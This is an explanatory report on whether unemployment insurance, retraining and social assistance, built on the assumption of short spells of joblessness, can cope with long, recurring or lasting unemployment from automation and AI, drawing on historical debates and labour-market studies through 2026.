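# Can welfare states cope with lasting or recurring unemployment caused by automation?

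## How unemployment insurance, retraining and income support came to assume short joblessness

Workers qualify for unemployment insurance through past work or contributions and can draw it for a limited time after losing a job. Most rich countries also provide public help with finding work or retraining, as well as social assistance, a last-resort income support based on present need rather than past contributions. Britain created the first compulsory national insurance scheme in 1911, and the United States followed with legislation in 1935. *Building Rights-Based Unemployment Protection Schemes* (2025), a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization, reports that 93 countries now have some unemployment protection in law.

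The designers of unemployment insurance, retraining and income support expected most people who lost a job to be back at work within weeks or a few months. Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines and software, could make that expectation wrong if it keeps people out of work for much longer, makes them lose jobs repeatedly, or leaves too few decent jobs.

### One worker, three layers

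A payroll clerk whose employer replaces the payroll office with software is a displaced worker, someone who loses an established job because the job disappears rather than through misconduct or choice. She registers at the public employment office and claims unemployment insurance, which she receives only if she has completed a qualifying period of past work or earnings. In most countries the payment is a share of her old wage, called the replacement rate. She must look for work and accept suitable offers, and the payments stop after a set time, called the benefit duration.

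The second layer runs alongside the first. The employment office tells her about vacancies and may pay for a course in another trade or subsidise an employer who hires her. If she finds a job at this stage, she does not reach the third layer.

When an unemployed clerk exhausts her insurance benefits, she can apply for social assistance in many countries, but officials first check her savings and household income. If her husband works, she may get nothing, even though she is no closer to finding a job. The ILO counts 38 countries that coordinate contributory and tax-financed schemes for the unemployed, and some do so to continue support after the insurance ends.

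How far she moves through these layers depends on why she is out of work. Frictional unemployment is the time a person takes to find a suitable vacancy. Cyclical unemployment comes from an economy-wide fall in spending, as in a recession, and recedes when spending recovers. Structural unemployment lasts longer, because the vacancies require other skills or are in other places. Technological unemployment occurs when machines or software replace labour. The clerk's technological unemployment will be a frictional gap of a few weeks if other firms still hire payroll clerks, but structural if none do. The number of jobs that automation removes is therefore not enough to predict how long their holders will stay out of work.

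*The Roles of Unemployment Insurance and Unemployment Assistance in Great Britain* (Merriam and Bochner, 1940) recounts that Parliament's first scheme, in 1911, insured only trades whose unemployment came from "a temporary oscillation" in business and left out those in permanent contraction. Benefit lasted at most 15 weeks in a year. When Parliament extended the scheme to nearly 12 million workers in 1920, it set the rates assuming that workers would have some savings to add to them. Mass unemployment overwhelmed those limits almost at once.

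### Beveridge's condition

*Social Insurance and Allied Services* (1942), a wartime report by the economist William Beveridge, became the plan for Britain's post-war social security. Beveridge wrote that the plan depended on three conditions outside it: children's allowances, a health service, and the "maintenance of employment", by which he meant avoiding mass unemployment. He gave five reasons for the last condition in a passage titled *Maintenance Of Employment*, which begins at paragraph 440.

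First, he argued that unconditional cash benefits, paid as of right, suit only short spells of unemployment, because after that "complete idleness even on an income demoralises". He therefore wanted later benefit to depend on attendance at a work or training centre, but admitted that no government could arrange this for men "by the million or the hundred thousand". Second, he argued that the only satisfactory test of whether someone is unemployed is an offer of work. In a slump officials have no work to offer, so they rely on elaborate contribution rules instead. Third, he thought that sick and injured people recover faster when employers want them, as employers did during the war.

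He considered the fourth reason the most important. He thought income security alone did so little for human happiness that it was hardly worth proposing by itself, and that the state should also use its powers to give everyone a reasonable chance of productive work. The fifth reason was that unemployment raises spending on benefits while shrinking the income that has to pay for them.

Beveridge expected some unemployment to continue and budgeted for an average rate of about 8½ per cent among insured employees. His budget could support that many people so long as joblessness was not "prolonged year after year for the same individual", which he ruled out. He noted that in 1913 and 1914 less than 5 per cent of all the unemployment in the insured industries came after a man's fifteenth week without work, and he thought it possible to make spells of more than 26 weeks rare in normal times.

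In *Benefits And Other Insurance Payments*, Beveridge proposed six months of unconditional benefit, a period that a minister could extend in a general depression. After that, anyone who attended a centre as required would continue to receive the same rate, without a means test or a time limit before pension age. In *Changes 7-13 Disability & Unemployment Benefits*, he explained that he would not cut the rate because a family's needs grow during a long spell of unemployment, as its other resources run out and it can no longer postpone some expenses. But he also feared that people might "settle down" to a benefit that was both adequate and endless. The centres were meant to prevent this and to improve people's capacity to earn. He said the arrangement would work only if employment policy kept the number of people reaching that stage "within reasonable numbers".

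The Labour government enacted most of the plan, but its National Insurance Bill stopped the ordinary benefit after 180 days, with extra days for people who had a good work record. Hansard (1946), the record of parliamentary debates, shows Labour backbenchers attacking the limit on 23 May. Sydney Silverman pointed out that ministers defended it as protection against the cost of long mass unemployment, although the scheme assumed that there would be none. If it did come, he said, the Treasury could take over the cost from the fund without the claimant losing the right to be paid. Herbert Morrison replied for the government that limited contributions could not buy unlimited benefits and that "we are legislating on the basis of limited unemployment". He also saw a merit in the limit because it would force governments to face long-term unemployment in Parliament repeatedly. The House kept the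 clause by 246 votes to 44.

Silverman had the stronger argument, because limiting what the fund owes does not require limiting what a person may claim. Morrison replied only that the state may review a case before it spends taxpayers' money. For a few years a tribunal could grant extended benefit at the Treasury's expense. That power lapsed on 4 July 1953. Two days later, an MP told the Commons that men who had used up their 180 days and had no additional days to draw were now on the books of the Assistance Board, which paid means-tested support (Hansard, 1953). John Boyd-Carpenter, the minister responsible in 1958, said the provision had been deliberately limited to five years to cover a transitional period (Hansard, 1958).

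MPs already had doubts about the training half of Beveridge's bargain in the 1946 debate. Kenneth Lindsay, who sat for the English universities, called most pre-war training "eyewash" unless it led to a specific place. Silverman agreed, and doubted that retraining engineers as miners or miners as engineers could cure a general collapse of employment.

### What a 3 per cent tax could buy

The American designers had arrived at a short limit some years earlier, by asking how many weeks of benefit a given tax would pay for. The Committee on Economic Security, which prepared President Franklin Roosevelt's social security proposals of 1935, recommended a tax on employers of 3 per cent of payroll. Its actuaries then calculated the longest benefit period that various tax rates could have funded, given the unemployment of recent years. The figures below assume benefits of half pay and a four-week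 wait before the first payment, and include the actuaries' allowance for extra costs and poor data.

| Payroll tax | Longest benefit on the 1922–33 record | Longest benefit on the 1922–30 record |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 4% | 15 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 5% | 21 weeks | 38 weeks |

The committee advised the states that a 3 per cent tax could not safely fund more than 16 weeks of benefit, or 15 if they gave additional weeks to people with long unbroken records. That advice matches the right-hand column, which leaves out the worst years of the Depression. With those years included, the same tax would have funded ten weeks. The committee expected the funds to last through "all minor depressions" but to run out in one as deep as the one that began in 1929. It also stated its assumption that, in ordinary times, most people who lose a job find another well before such a benefit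 ends.

The promised benefit was modest. The average employed wage earner in 1932 made $1,199 a year, or about $23 a week. After losing a job, that person would have received nothing for four weeks and then about $11.50 a week for up to 16 weeks, or about $184 in total. The actuaries allowed one week of benefit for every four weeks worked, so the full 16 weeks required 64 weeks of employment.

There is a feature of the table that bears directly on automation. Moving from 3 to 5 per cent raises revenue by two thirds, yet it more than doubles the weeks of benefit. Later weeks are cheap, presumably because few claimants are still there to draw them. If S(t) is the share of claimants still jobless t weeks after payments begin, a limit of D weeks costs, per claimant,

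weekly benefit × [S(0) + S(1) + … + S(D − 1)].

Slower re-employment raises both spending on unemployment insurance and the number of people who exhaust their benefits, even when the number of people losing jobs stays the same. The exit rates in this example are invented for illustration. If a tenth of the remaining claimants find work each week, then under a 16-week limit the average claimant draws about 8 weeks of benefit, and 19 per cent exhaust their benefits. If only 3 per cent find work each week, the average rises to about 13 weeks, and 61 per cent exhaust their benefits. The fund therefore pays out more than half as much again, and more than three times as many people need the next layer of support.

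When the Committee on Economic Security reported in 1935, about ten million Americans had no employment other than relief work. The committee wanted to turn this emergency relief work into a permanent policy of "employment assurance". Public jobs would expand in slumps and continue on a smaller scale in good times, partly for stranded communities and declining industries. Workers who exhausted their cash unemployment benefits would receive a certificate for a place on any available public project, without a means test, though only one member of a household could hold such a job. The committee preferred to spend general tax revenue on these jobs rather than on longer cash benefits.

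Merriam and Bochner, who worked in the research bureau of the American social security administration, wrote that the designers had conceived insurance as "a rather narrow first line" of defence, and that the existing work relief had no doubt made them more willing to accept the actuaries' limits. By 1940, the two observed, many workers were already moving back and forth between insurance and relief because the benefit ended so soon. The short cash benefit remained, but the federal work programme closed in 1943, when the war had absorbed the unemployed, and Congress created no permanent successor.

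### Who was supposed to deal with long joblessness

The founders of unemployment insurance planned for people who stayed out of work, but through other policies. Beveridge relied on full-employment policy and training centres, and Roosevelt's committee relied on public work. Germany in 1927 and Britain in 1934 used separate assistance schemes for people in need. The Committee on Economic Security's *Social Security in America* (1937) concluded from the European record that extending insurance beyond regularly employed people had "invariably converted it into a relief measure" and brought it into disrepute. On that view, paying benefits for only a short time protects the fund, and therefore the claimant's right to be paid without a means test.

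Unemployment insurance was designed to stop paying after some months, when full employment policies and public jobs were meant to take over. The weakness was that these policies were less secure than the insurance. Insurance was backed by law and earmarked contributions, but full employment and public jobs depended on governments continuing to support them, and later governments could abandon them without repealing anyone's benefit. Whether a country can cope with longer joblessness depends on what has become of these policies.

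Countries also organised unemployment support differently from the start, and some of those differences remain. Britain chose a single national fund with flat contributions and flat benefits. Farman and Perrins, in *The New British System of Social Security* (1947), describe national assistance for those who did not qualify and a government commitment to full employment supporting the whole system. Germany built three tiers: insurance funded by employers and workers; an emergency benefit, four fifths of it paid by central government, for insured people in need who had exhausted their rights or not yet earned them; and local relief. Denmark, Norway, Finland and Sweden began by subsidising voluntary funds, mostly run by trade unions, and all but Norway still use such funds. In the United States, each state runs its own scheme within a federal framework. The 1935 plan let employers offset up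 to 90 per cent of the federal payroll tax with their payments into a state fund. It also allowed experience rating, which means charging higher unemployment insurance tax to employers whose former staff claim more. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* still describes the American programme as "temporary and partial wage replacement".

### Three ways joblessness could outlast the design

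*A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes two camps in forecasts about AI and work. One expects AI to reallocate labour gradually, as earlier technologies did, and the other expects it to hollow out the working class within a decade. The first camp tends to ask for retraining and the second for a basic income. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) argues that if AI raises unemployment only briefly, governments should insure incomes and help people move between sectors. If joblessness is large and persistent, it argues, they should guarantee an income and worry less about promoting employment. Both accounts leave out people who repeatedly find and lose work, so it is useful to add recurring unemployment as a third scenario. The American rules of 1935 are simple enough to show how the three scenarios differ.

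In a long transition, displaced workers find new work, but only after their benefits run out. Suppose the payroll clerk has worked for five years without a claim and needs a full year to find her next job. The 1935 plan would have given her four weeks without pay and then at most 25 weeks of benefits, including every additional week allowed for a good record. She would have no benefits for the last 23 weeks of her search. A long transition therefore strains the benefit duration and retraining, which has to be good enough to shorten the search. It strains the finances less, because she eventually goes back to work and her employer pays in again.

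Recurring joblessness means moving repeatedly between short jobs and gaps without work. Under the one-for-four rule, someone who works for twelve weeks and is then out of work for twelve earns three weeks of benefit each time. They wait four weeks, receive benefit for three, and then get nothing for the remaining five. They never appear in the statistics on long-term unemployment, which start at 27 weeks in the United States and at a year in most other countries. The qualifying period and the waiting time cause the shortfall. A longer maximum benefit period would not help, because this person has worked too little to reach even the existing one.

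Lasting job scarcity means there are permanently too few adequately paid jobs for the people who want them. All of Beveridge's practical worries then return together. Employment offices have no job offers with which to test whether claimants are willing to work, training centres fill up with people for whom there are no vacancies, and contributions from wages fall while claims rise. Paying benefits for longer only delays when they run out. More people then rely on social assistance, or whatever a government replaces it with, and more of the money has to come from sources other than wages.

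A country could face all three at once, with office workers in a long transition and casual workers in and out of jobs. Officials can't easily tell which one they are dealing with, because a displaced clerk in her sixth month without work looks much the same in the first scenario as in the third. British ministers had this difficulty in the 1920s, when they mistook a lasting slump for a temporary emergency and, as Merriam and Bochner recount, kept extending the insurance scheme for people it was never meant to support.

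## Whether automation makes joblessness last or recur

Which scenario a country faces depends on how much new work appears for people as machines take over existing work, and on how soon displaced workers can get it.

### Old tasks, new tasks and the wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks that firms assign either to people or to capital (machines and software). A payroll clerk, for example, enters hours, works out deductions, chases missing timesheets and handles payslip disputes. Software may take over the data entry and deductions and leave her the rest, so her job can change a good deal before it disappears.

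When capital takes over a task, the labour share falls. That is the part of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) that goes to workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call its fall the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, and if sales grow as a result, firms need more people for the tasks that remain. New tasks can appear as well. Where people have a comparative advantage in them, meaning that firms do better by giving these tasks to people than to machines, both the labour share and the demand for labour go up. This is the reinstatement effect. An identity ties the three forces together:

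wage bill = value added × labour share.

A hypothetical company has value added of $10 million and pays 60 per cent of it ($6 million) in wages. If automating tasks cuts this labour share to 50 per cent, the wage bill falls to $5 million unless value added grows. Value added must grow by 20 per cent to keep the wage bill at $6 million. If the company also creates new tasks for people and the labour share recovers to 55 per cent, growth of about 9 per cent is enough. A smaller wage bill can mean fewer jobs, lower pay or some of each.

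Acemoglu and Restrepo use American industry data to explain why employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper. They attribute the slowdown to automation displacing workers faster, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks for workers and slower productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry totals rather than counting new tasks directly, so the contribution of each is an estimate. The findings still weaken the common assurance that new work always turns up in time, and they describe a shift against labour that began before people used chatbots at work.

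### What each scenario requires

In a long transition, growth and new tasks eventually replace the lost work, but in occupations or places that displaced workers need many months to reach. The total number of jobs could remain steady throughout. For example, an accounts office may close in one town while a hospital forty miles away cannot find technicians.

For joblessness to recur, new tasks must keep appearing and machines must keep taking them over, so that each new job ends fairly soon. Employers who doubt that people will keep doing a task for long also have a reason to hire on short contracts. Workers are then harmed by losing jobs often, even if they find each new one quickly. Someone whose jobs last J weeks on average, with gaps of G weeks between them, is out of work for a share G/(J + G) of the time. With 12-week gaps, that share is about 5 per cent if jobs last four years and 25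 per cent if they last 36 weeks.

Automation would cause a lasting shortage of jobs only if it displaced workers faster than economic growth and new tasks created work for them, and did so for years. Even then, the unemployment rate might stay low. People without savings take whatever work they can find, so a shortage of adequately paid jobs can lead to falling pay rather than high unemployment.

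### How one spell becomes a lasting one

People who have been out of work for a year find jobs more slowly than people who lost a job last month. Part of the reason may be that those with the best chances find work first, leaving behind those with worse chances. Suppose half of a group of claimants have a 40 per cent chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average chance among those still unemployed falls from 25 per cent in the first month to about 12 per cent six months later, although nobody's own chance has changed. Economists use the term duration dependence when a longer spell of unemployment itself reduces a person's chances.

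*Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo, 2013) used an experiment to separate the effect of long unemployment from differences between applicants. The researchers sent 12,054 invented CVs to 3,040 real online vacancies in sales, customer service and office administration in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. About a quarter of the applicants appeared to be in work. The rest appeared to have been out of work for 1 to 36 months, with the length assigned at random, so the long-term unemployed applicants were no worse on paper than the others. The researchers then counted the employers who called back to arrange an interview.

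In an experiment by Kroft and colleagues, about 7 per cent of applications brought a callback after one month without work. By eight months the rate had fallen roughly 45 per cent, to about 4 per cent, and it hardly changed after that. The researchers compare this drop with an earlier experiment in which applicants with black-sounding names received about 33 per cent fewer callbacks than those with white-sounding names.

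The drop was steeper in cities with low unemployment. The penalty for a longer gap almost vanished where unemployment was about 2.5 percentage points above the average city's. Kroft and colleagues explain this by what employers infer from a gap. In a strong market, a manager may suspect that other firms have already interviewed and rejected the applicant, but in a weak market many good applicants have been out of work for months, so the manager learns little from a gap. The result fits less well with the idea that employers avoid the long-term unemployed because their skills fade, since skills should fade in a weak market too.

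Unlike earlier experiments, Farber, Silverman and von Wachter's *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* found no link between the length of unemployment and callbacks for experienced, college-educated women applying for office support jobs. To test whether age explained the conflict, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, returned to the same eight American cities in 2017 with applicants aged 22 to 61. Callback rates did not differ among applicants with gaps of up to 24 weeks, but fell from 11.6 per cent at 24 weeks to 9.1 per cent at 52 weeks. The pattern was much the same at every age, so age was not the explanation, and the conflict remains unexplained.

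Employers probably penalise applicants who have been out of work for about a year or more, at least for office jobs, but the size of the penalty and when it starts are uncertain. A callback is also only one step towards a job. If employers prefer the recently unemployed, those applicants get the interviews instead, so the penalty affects who waits longest more than how many people are waiting. It can therefore turn a long transition into permanent exclusion for some workers even as the number of jobs recovers. If jobs stayed scarce, the penalty would matter less than the lack of vacancies.

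Automation adds a problem that these experiments could not capture, because the invented applicants were looking for work that still existed. When new software arrives, a clerk's knowledge of payroll rules may lose most of its market value, even if she has forgotten nothing and has not been unemployed for long. If she then has to move into an unfamiliar occupation, she competes as a beginner from the first week.

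Taking a stopgap job may not help her either. In their 2017 experiment, Farber and colleagues found a callback rate of 12.6 per cent for unemployed applicants and 10.2 per cent for applicants holding a lower-quality interim job. The difference appeared only for better office posts, such as executive assistant or office manager. It still matters for recurring joblessness, because a person who takes a lower-quality job after losing a better one may find it harder to return to her former kind of work.

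### How long the damage lasted in earlier cases

Workers who lose long-held jobs tend to earn less even after they find new ones. The standard study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left distressed firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25 per cent of earnings a year, and were substantial even for those who found new jobs in similar firms. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, found that losses were larger when unemployment was high. American men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the following two decades, compared with 2.8 years when it was above 8 per cent. Unemployment insurance covers little of this because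 it pays only while someone is out of work.

When many people in one place lose their jobs at once, they spend less in local shops and restaurants, and those employers cut back too. The best-documented recent case followed the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 2000. Because trade caused those job losses, the case is evidence about how labour markets adjust to a large loss of jobs, but it is not direct evidence about what software can do.

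In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared American commuting zones, clusters of counties where people live and work, that had many factories making goods China also exported with zones that had few. They measured the change in the share of the population in work from 2000 to three later dates, the last near the end of the 2010s. The import surge levelled off in 2010. If local economies recovered within a few years, the gap between the two groups of zones should have closed by 2019.

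Manufacturing employment, total employment and income per head were all still lower in the areas more exposed to import competition. Over the whole period, this competition cut the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, and 86 per cent of that loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate. In an area with 100,000 people of working age, that would mean about 1,540 fewer manufacturing jobs and about 1,320 fewer people in work of any kind, with other local employers taking on very few of those who lost manufacturing jobs.

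Bertrand (2021), commenting on the study, noted that people broadly failed to move to places with more jobs, as economists had expected them to do. *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), an earlier summary by the same researchers, reported that exposed workers also changed jobs more often and earned less over their lifetimes. The shock thus caused lasting joblessness for some people and repeated job loss for others. Some of those without work stopped looking, so they were no longer counted as unemployed, and many came to depend on benefits other than unemployment insurance.

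Comparing areas shows how much worse hard-hit places did than sheltered ones, but not whether the country as a whole lost jobs, since it could have gained them elsewhere. In their 2016 summary, however, Autor and colleagues wrote that the offsetting gains in other American industries had "yet to materialize". A long transition can outlast any unemployment benefit by a decade or more, even after the original shock has stopped growing.

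### AI and jobs up to late 2026

The most detailed American evidence on AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. Then they compared employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

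The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

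Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Departures, whether by dismissal or by choice, became rarer in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Young people's employment fell most where people used the AI model Claude mainly to hand over whole tasks, and did not fall in the same way where people used it more to assist their own work. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and other occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

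Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The size of the remaining gap depends on which other differences between occupations the analysis controls for. The estimates below compare 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

| Differences taken into account | Employment gap by June 2026 | Approximate 95% range |
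|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but controlling for education halves it. Something other than AI could have hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But AI is best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of the effect of AI. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35 per cent graduates, so the effects of AI and education are very hard to separate.

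Another doubt concerns timing, because exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic and some of their later decline only undid that boom. By November 2022, though, they were back at about their 2018–19 position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen some 17 points below it. An economy-wide slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, because they are the ones looking for a first job. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar split in jobs that do not require a degree, which people enter at younger ages.

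A larger problem is that the payroll sample may not represent the country. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some young people may have gone to small firms that the sample misses. The 19 per cent figure therefore describes many large employers well, but it is too high for all young Americans in exposed work.

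A broader but cruder measure is the number of missing office jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (between 4 and 5 per cent) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

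Only the fall of 700,000 is a count of jobs that once existed. The 1.5 million depends on a trend line, and a different starting year would give a different number. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. *Rough time for office workers* (Burning Glass Institute, February 2026) lists over-hiring and streamlining alongside automation as reasons for the decline. Job advertisements offer a closer link to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged across the broader economy. That difference is real but too small to account for 1.5 million jobs by itself.

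Other researchers have found little or no effect on employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. They detected no change in employment in occupations heavily exposed to AI but estimated that real wage growth there had fallen by 6.7 per cent, with the largest losses among low-paid service workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

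These findings conflict less than they seem. People aged 22 to 25 make up under a tenth of the ADP sample, so a steep fall in their employment barely changes the average for a whole occupation. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly used AI as an assistant and few firms could give it whole jobs to do. The disagreement over pay is harder to settle. Edlich and Slok find lower wage growth, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in how base salaries changed. The payroll records seem the better guide to what any one worker earns because they follow individual people.

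By late 2026, researchers had found that hiring of young people into office jobs exposed to AI had weakened at many American employers, and that the white-collar sector had stopped growing. AI is a plausible cause of some of this, because the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, was largest where people used AI to replace tasks, and was larger in the states where people used AI most. No study has yet shown how much of it would have happened without AI.

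Very little of this change would show up in unemployment insurance claims, because most of the people affected have not lost a job and many lack the work record needed to claim benefits. There may be exceptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence, from a California study of benefit claims, of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

### Will the new work go to people?

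The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, expects AI to reshuffle work much as earlier technologies did. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even this optimistic forecast includes a long transition for millions of people. About 11 million workers in declining occupations (the range is 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Employers ask for a credential or certificate in around 85 per cent of growing jobs.

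The main argument that automation does not cause lasting joblessness is historical. Employment and real wages eventually grew after computers spread, as they had after earlier waves of technology, partly because new kinds of work appeared that nobody had predicted. A list of the tasks AI can do today leaves out jobs that do not exist yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note this limit in their own exposure measures, though they decline to forecast.

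Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). That forecast covers only part of the workforce. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the more extreme possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if there is a limit to what people can do and machines reach it. Korinek and Suh do not say which scenario will happen.

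The argument for mass displacement is that AI is more general than earlier machines. A loom could not learn the jobs that cheap cloth created, so people took them. AI may learn a new task as soon as a firm invents one, in which case new tasks would not put displaced workers back into jobs. This is a serious reason to doubt that employment will recover as it did after earlier automation. But for mass displacement to happen, AI would have to be capable, cheaper than people, and acceptable to customers and regulators across most of the economy.

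The two views therefore differ on who will do the new work. If AI resembles earlier technologies, output in exposed industries will grow and some occupations will shrink, but the share of working-age people in decently paid jobs will be about the same a few years later. If AI displaces most labour, that share will keep falling while output grows, in good years as well as recessions, and job losses will spread from beginners to experienced staff.

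So far the evidence leans towards the first prediction, with some warning signs. Growth in less exposed occupations has offset most of the fall in young people's employment in exposed ones, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample was only about 2 per cent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. But employment in every older group grew over the same period, by as much as 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 40. Among 26-to-30-year-olds, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If that gap widens, and similar gaps open among workers in their thirties and forties without matching growth elsewhere, the case for lasting job scarcity will be much stronger.

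## Time limits on unemployment benefit

Rich countries differ widely in how long a displaced worker can draw unemployment insurance. *Les allocations chômage en France sont-elles trop généreuses ?* (2026), by Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance, gives the shortest and longest benefit durations in eleven European countries. Six of those countries are shown below. The figures exclude extra months for older workers or for family circumstances.

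| Country | Shortest benefit duration | Longest benefit duration |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 24 months | 24 months |
| Netherlands | 3 months | 24 months |
| Spain | 4 months | 24 months |
| France | 6 months | 18 months |
| Sweden | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| Germany | 6 months | 12 months |

Since February 2023, the French maximum has depended on the state of the labour market, and Unédic (2023) put the resulting cut in the maximum at 25 per cent. Claimants aged 55 or 56 can still draw benefit for 22½ months, according to the French government site Service-Public. Limits tend to be shorter outside continental Europe. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. workers get fewer months of unemployment benefits* lists 2019 maximums of about ten months in Canada, nine in Japan and six in the United Kingdom.

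In the United States each state sets its own limit. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* lists the maximums in force in late 2026. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but 16 have lower limits, and Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee stop at 12. Massachusetts has the longest limit, at 30 weeks. Many claimants get fewer weeks than their state's maximum because their entitlement also depends on past earnings. In Texas a claim can last from 10 to 26 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2025).

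Some governments are now shortening the time they pay unemployment benefit, to save money. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in its survey *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits* that Iceland is cutting its maximum from 30 months to 18 and Belgium is introducing a limit of at most two years.

Under any of these limits, more people run out of benefit before finding a job when claimants find work more slowly. If every claimant has the same chance p of finding a job each week, the share still jobless after D weeks is (1 − p)^D.

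| Benefit duration | Share who exhaust benefit with an 8% weekly chance of a job | Share who exhaust benefit with a 2% weekly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 37% | 78% |
| 26 weeks | 11% | 59% |
| 52 weeks | 1% | 35% |
| 104 weeks | under 0.1% | 12% |

Under a 26-week limit, one claimant in nine uses up their benefit in the faster market, compared with most claimants in the slower one. To reduce the slower market's share to 11 per cent, the state would have to pay benefit for up to 107 weeks. The average claimant there would then draw about 44 weeks of benefit, compared with 11 in the faster market, so the same protection would cost four times as much per claim.

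Existing time limits affect a sizeable minority of recipients. In France, about a fifth of exits from unemployment benefit happen because the entitlement runs out, according to the French treasury, DG Trésor. Across OECD countries, two out of three jobseekers received no unemployment benefit before the pandemic, and the OECD's *Income support for jobseekers* lists maximum durations as one reason.

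### Why economists favour a limit

A claimant who knows that her benefit will continue can afford to apply for fewer jobs or to hold out for a better one. Economists call this moral hazard: insurance weakens the effort to avoid or end the loss it covers. The Baily–Chetty condition, named after the economists Martin Baily and Raj Chetty, weighs that cost against the good the benefit does. At the best replacement rate,

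γ × (Δc ÷ c) = ε ÷ e.

On the left, Δc ÷ c is the share by which people's spending falls when they lose a job, and γ measures how strongly they dislike such a fall. Their product is how much more a dollar is worth to someone out of work than to someone in work. If spending falls by 10 per cent and γ is 2, the dollar is worth about 20 per cent more. On the right, ε, an elasticity, is the percentage by which time out of work grows when the replacement rate rises by 1 per cent, and e is the share of the workforce in employment. The right-hand side is the extra cost, per dollar added to benefits, of people staying out of work longer.

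Cohen and Ganong (2025), in *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance*, put values on these terms for the United States. They set γ at 2 and used an older estimate that spending falls by 22 per cent with no benefit, and by less as the replacement rate rises. At the average replacement rate of 43.5 per cent, spending falls by about 11 per cent, which makes a dollar of benefit worth 21 cents more to the person receiving it. But longer claims add about 36 cents to the cost of each dollar. The gain and the added cost are equal at a replacement rate of 28 per cent, which is lower than American states typically pay.

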